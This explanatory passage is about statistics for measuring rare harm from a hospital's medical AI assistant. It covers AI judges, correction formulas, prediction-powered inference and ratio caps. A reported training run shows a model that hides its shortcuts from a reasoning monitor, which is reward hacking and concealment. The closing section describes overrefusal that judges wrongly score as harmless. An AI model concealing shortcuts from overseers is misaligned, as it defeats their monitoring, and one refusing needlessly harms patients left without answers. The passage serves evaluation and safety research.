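Even rare harm matters when a model answers many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that some models receive billions a day. If 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful, a billion answers would include 100,000 harmful ones. The paper estimates such rates with fewer samples by drawing them from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and weighting each sample to correct for this. If the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it once in ten, 1,000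 samples from the unsafe version will contain about 100 examples, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The same number of samples from the real model would usually contain none.

This reduces the number of samples, but someone still has to recognise the harm in them. It also helps little with harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives.

Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For misuse, the better of two methods had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, so it was typically wrong by a factor of at least five. Such a forecast can help a hospital decide where to look, but it can't replace the 30,000 labelled answers.

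### When the questions change

Suppose the baseline harms 0.1% of patients who ask routine questions and 5% of those who ask about a new drug. If questions about the drug rise from 1% of the total to 10%, the baseline's harm rate rises from about 0.15% to 0.59%, although the baseline hasn't changed.

Clipping with old records can then exceed its limit. A ratio cap that applies to every prompt still keeps harm to at most β times the baseline's, but the hospital has to multiply β by 0.59% instead of the 0.15% it measured last year. CLUCB can adjust if its features identify questions about the drug and the weights on those features stay the same. Conservative UCB can't adjust because it assumes each option has one fixed average.

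### A judge that misses more of one policy's harm

Clinicians can't read every answer, so a hospital will probably use an AI judge, a language model that labels answers as harmful or harmless. Judges make mistakes, which matter most when they differ between the two policies being compared.

| | Baseline | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 1% | 2% |
| Share of harm the judge catches | 90% | 40% |
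| Measured harm rate | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Harm the judge misses | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Measured harm has fallen even though true harm has doubled. More data doesn't help, because with 100,000 answers from each policy, the false improvement would be statistically significant. A conservative learner that relies on this judge would treat the adapted model as safer than the baseline and use it more. The adapted model would also pass a check against a 1% limit.

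This can happen even if the judge isn't told which policy wrote an answer. It only has to be worse at recognising harm in the kind of answer the adapted model tends to give. The baseline's mistakes might be crude, such as recommending ten tablets instead of one, while the adapted model gives a plausible dose that is wrong for a patient with kidney disease.

Adaptation tends to widen the gap between measured and true harm. Any method that favours answers the judge scores well also favours harmful answers that the judge misses, as best-of-N does with an imperfect reward model. In the extreme case, the hospital removes every answer that the judge flags, and the measured rate of harm falls to zero whatever the true rate is.

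Google has reported a similar effect in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a forum page, quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

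A monitor that relied on the model disclosing its shortcuts could therefore have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs, undisclosed ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in disclosure. It was only one small run, but a hospital that trains its assistant against its own harm monitor should expect a similar problem.

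### Correcting the judge's rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a standard formula recovers the true rate:

true harm = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the judge's error rates from answers that both people and the judge have labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

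When harm is rare, the formula is sensitive to small errors in the judge's assumed false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of harmless answers. It flags 5.85% of all answers, and the formula correctly returns 1%. If the false-alarm rate is actually 4% but the hospital uses 5% in the formula, the estimate is −0.16%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled answers give an interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare accuracy scores, but it is too wide to check a harm limit of 1%.

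Lee and colleagues show that the judge's error rates can be measured once, on the baseline, and reused for every new policy if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. The hospital's example does not meet this condition. Dividing both measured rates by the baseline's catch rate of 90% gives 1% for the baseline and 0.89% for the adapted model, so the adapted model still appears safer after the correction, even though it is more harmful.

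*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure with real models. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows the difference estimated with each judge.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
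| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The estimates in the first two rows favored the wrong model, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, and the correction made the error larger. Separate error rates for each model gave intervals about 100 points wide. The estimate in the last row had the correct sign but overstated the difference.

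Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler recommends measuring this first, using the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For Gemma's answers, the judges scored only 0.09 and 0.18. But similar scores for two models don't make it safe to use the same error rates for both. On maths questions, the scores were not clearly different and the models were almost equally accurate, yet shared error rates still produced a confident difference of 6 to 9 points between the models.

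### Having people check a sample

*Prediction-powered inference*, the method in the last row of Fiedler's table, doesn't need the judge's separate error rates. The judge labels many answers from the new policy, clinicians label a random sample of that policy's answers, and the hospital calculates

corrected harm = judge's rate − average of (judge's label − clinician's label).

Suppose the judge flags 0.8% of 100,000 answers from the adapted model. Clinicians read another 2,000 and find 40 harmful ones, of which the judge flagged 16. The judge's rate minus the clinicians' rate on this sample is (16 − 40)/2,000, or −1.2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 0.8% + 1.2% = 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*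 (2026) adds that each extra answer the judge labels makes the estimate more precise without adding bias.

That precision is limited, though, because the correction comes from the clinicians' sample. By the paper's variance formula, the estimate in this example is accurate to within about half a percentage point. Clinicians working without the judge would need to read about 3,300 answers to match that accuracy, so the judge saves them less than half the work.

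False alarms make the saving much smaller. If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of harmless answers, the basic method is less precise than ignoring the judge. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are poor, but even the best weight in this example, about 0.15, reduces the variance by only 13%.

Very small samples are even worse at detecting rare harm. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for its software. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, its corrected tests controlled their false-positive rate even when several kinds of judge bias occurred together. But at a harm rate of 1%, a sample of 15 has an 86% chance of containing no harmful answers. Tests on so few labels may be suitable for comparing average quality, but they can't show that a medical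 assistant rarely harms anyone.

Measuring very rare harm still takes large samples when a judge is used, because only people who read the answers the judge passed can find the harm it missed. They must read about 30,000 of those answers to show that the rate of missed harm is below 1 in 10,000. Clinicians also make mistakes, and the correction reproduces their mistakes.

### Auditing each new policy

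Prediction-powered inference needs clinicians to label answers from every policy it evaluates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) aims to reduce this labeling by adjusting the judge's scores on the baseline, then using a small labeled sample from each new policy to test whether the adjustment still holds. If the average error on that sample clearly differs from zero, the evaluator has to readjust the scores or make no claim about how good the policy is.

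They tested the adjustment on 4,961 prompts and five policies. It worked for a near-copy of the baseline, a stronger model and a model with a different prompt. It failed for a policy designed to be unhelpful, overstating that policy's quality by 0.31 on average, and the audit detected the error. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict a more expensive one, but not that either agrees with people.

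An audit can also pass because it is too small. In the hospital's example, the judge misses harm in 1.2% of the adapted model's answers. If clinicians read 100 of these answers, they have a 30% chance of finding none of the missed harm.

Using records that clinicians have already labelled avoids the problem of a judge that treats policies differently, because an answer that was harmful under the baseline is harmful under any policy. But the hospital then has to reweight those records. Landesberg and Narayan found that, for open-ended text, reweighting ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 94% for fresh answers scored by the adjusted judge. The baseline had rarely written the kind of answer that the new policies typically gave.

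### Pessimistic bounds

A ratio cap limits how much harm the judge can miss, since missed harm is a kind of harm too. If the judge gives the same verdict on the same answer whichever policy wrote it, then

true harm ≤ measured harm + β × (the baseline's missed harm).

In the example, the judge misses harm in 0.1% of the baseline's answers. Under a cap of β = 2, it can miss harm in at most 0.2% of the adapted model's answers, so a measured harm rate of 0.8% means a true rate of at most 1%. The adapted model in the table breaks this cap, because its missed harm is 12 times the baseline's.

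This may be the most practical protection, since clinicians need to audit only the baseline. If they read 3,000 of its answers and find no harm that the judge missed, they can be 95% confident that missed harm occurs in fewer than 0.1% of its answers. The result still holds after updates if the judge and the mix of prompts don't change and every update keeps to the same cap relative to the frozen baseline. The drawback is that β must be small, which limits how far the model can improve.

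The hospital can also count missing outcomes as harm. If it loses track of 5% of patients and 0.5% of the others came to harm, the true rate could be as high as about 5.5%. This bound is valid but too loose for checking a limit of 1%, so the hospital would do better to find those patients.

In a more ambitious version of the question, AISI asks whether a system that can't work out exactly what people value can still learn lower and upper bounds on the true reward that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. A hospital's system could then be limited to answers whose lower bound was acceptable. But it would never give a new answer that had no link to tested ones. Conservative learners have the same difficulty with written answers.

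### Harm that can't be undone

A hospital can learn little about irreversible harm from an average, even one it measures perfectly. Suppose each answer from one system has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death. Another system has a 1 in 10,000 chance that its next update contains a fault that kills every patient who uses it. Both have the same expected harm per patient. Yet a hospital with 10,000 patients would expect about one death from the first system, while the second would almost certainly cause none but could kill them all. Even 30,000 harmless answers from before the update would be no evidence about whether the update contains the fault.

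The average harm per answer can also understate the risk to one person who asks many questions. If one answer in 1,000 does lasting harm, a patient who asks 100 questions in a year has a 9.5% chance of suffering it, and later good answers don't undo it. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions.

AISI poses several questions about settings where one error could do large-scale harm. It asks whether methods like those of online training could work on *candidate* actions, before the system carries any out. It also asks how to restrict what a system can do in the small share of cases where its safety training fails. In the hospital, for example, the assistant could be prevented from telling a patient to stop a medicine unless a pharmacist approves. Such a rule limits the damage from wrong answers without requiring anyone to estimate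 how often they occur.

AISI also asks for a learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero even when the environment contains irreversible "trap" states and the true environment is not among the algorithm's hypotheses. It knows of no earlier work on this. The usual proofs let a learner try everything at least once, but a learner that enters a trap even once cannot undo the harm.

### When refusing does harm

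A system that isn't sure an answer is safe can refuse to give one. Many proofs count refusals as harmless. The theorem for consensus sampling does, and InferenceGuard's theorem can rely on refusals that use none of the harm allowance. But a patient who asks at night about a missed insulin dose and gets no answer may skip the dose or take it twice.

Suppose the hospital's baseline harms 1% of patients overall, but 5% of those who ask the hardest tenth of questions. If the system refuses all of these questions and refusing does no harm, the overall rate falls to 0.5%. But if 8% of the patients it turns away are harmed because they delay treatment, the overall rate rises to 1.3%. Refusing reduces harm only if it harms fewer patients than answering would have, and the hospital can't tell whether it does without following up the patients who got no answer.

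An AI judge that reads only the text will nearly always label a refusal as harmless, even when the refusal leads to harm. The measurement error therefore differs between policies, because the judge misses more of the harm caused by a model that refuses more often. A hospital that selects for low measured harm could end up with an assistant that refuses most questions.

A system that always refuses also makes a poor baseline, because the comparison is informative only if the baseline answers patients' questions. If the hospital treats refusals as harmless, requiring no more harm than this baseline rules out any answer that carries risk. A ratio cap rules out every answer, since the baseline gives each one zero probability. If the constraint instead requires at least as much usefulness as the baseline, and a refusal is worth nothing, any policy satisfies it.

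Passing difficult questions to staff is safer than refusing them, but it takes time. If the assistant receives 10,000 questions a day and passes on a tenth of them, staff need about 83 hours a day to answer them at five minutes each. The hospital can also apply the ratio cap to referrals and refusals. If the baseline refuses 2% of the time, a cap of 2 lets the adapted model refuse at most 4% of the time, and harm from refusals at most doubles.

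Refusing also slows learning, because the system gets no feedback on the answers it withholds, which are often the ones it most needs to learn about. AISI asks whether a system could refuse unsafe or uncertain cases while its overseer still learns as much as possible and the total regret stays bounded. For the hospital, that regret would have to include the harm to patients who got no answer.
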